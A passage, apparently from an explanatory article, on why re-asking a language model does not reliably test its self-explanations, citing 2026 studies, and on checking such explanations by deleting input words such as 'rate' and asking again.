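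Asking the model again is not a reliable check. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that changes in wording can alter a model's account of its own state even when that state stays the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's answers and explanations can both vary when it receives the same input twice.

Editing the input and repeating the question is a better check. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' system costs one or two dollars, but an editor can run a simpler check by hand. If the model attributes its choice of "interest" to the word "rate", the editor can delete the word and ask for the subject several times. If the answer changes, "rate" probably mattered, though the edit may have disturbed the text in other ways. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used "rate", or "discount" may have been enough on its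 own, as it was for the "either" model, so the editor has to try other deletions too.
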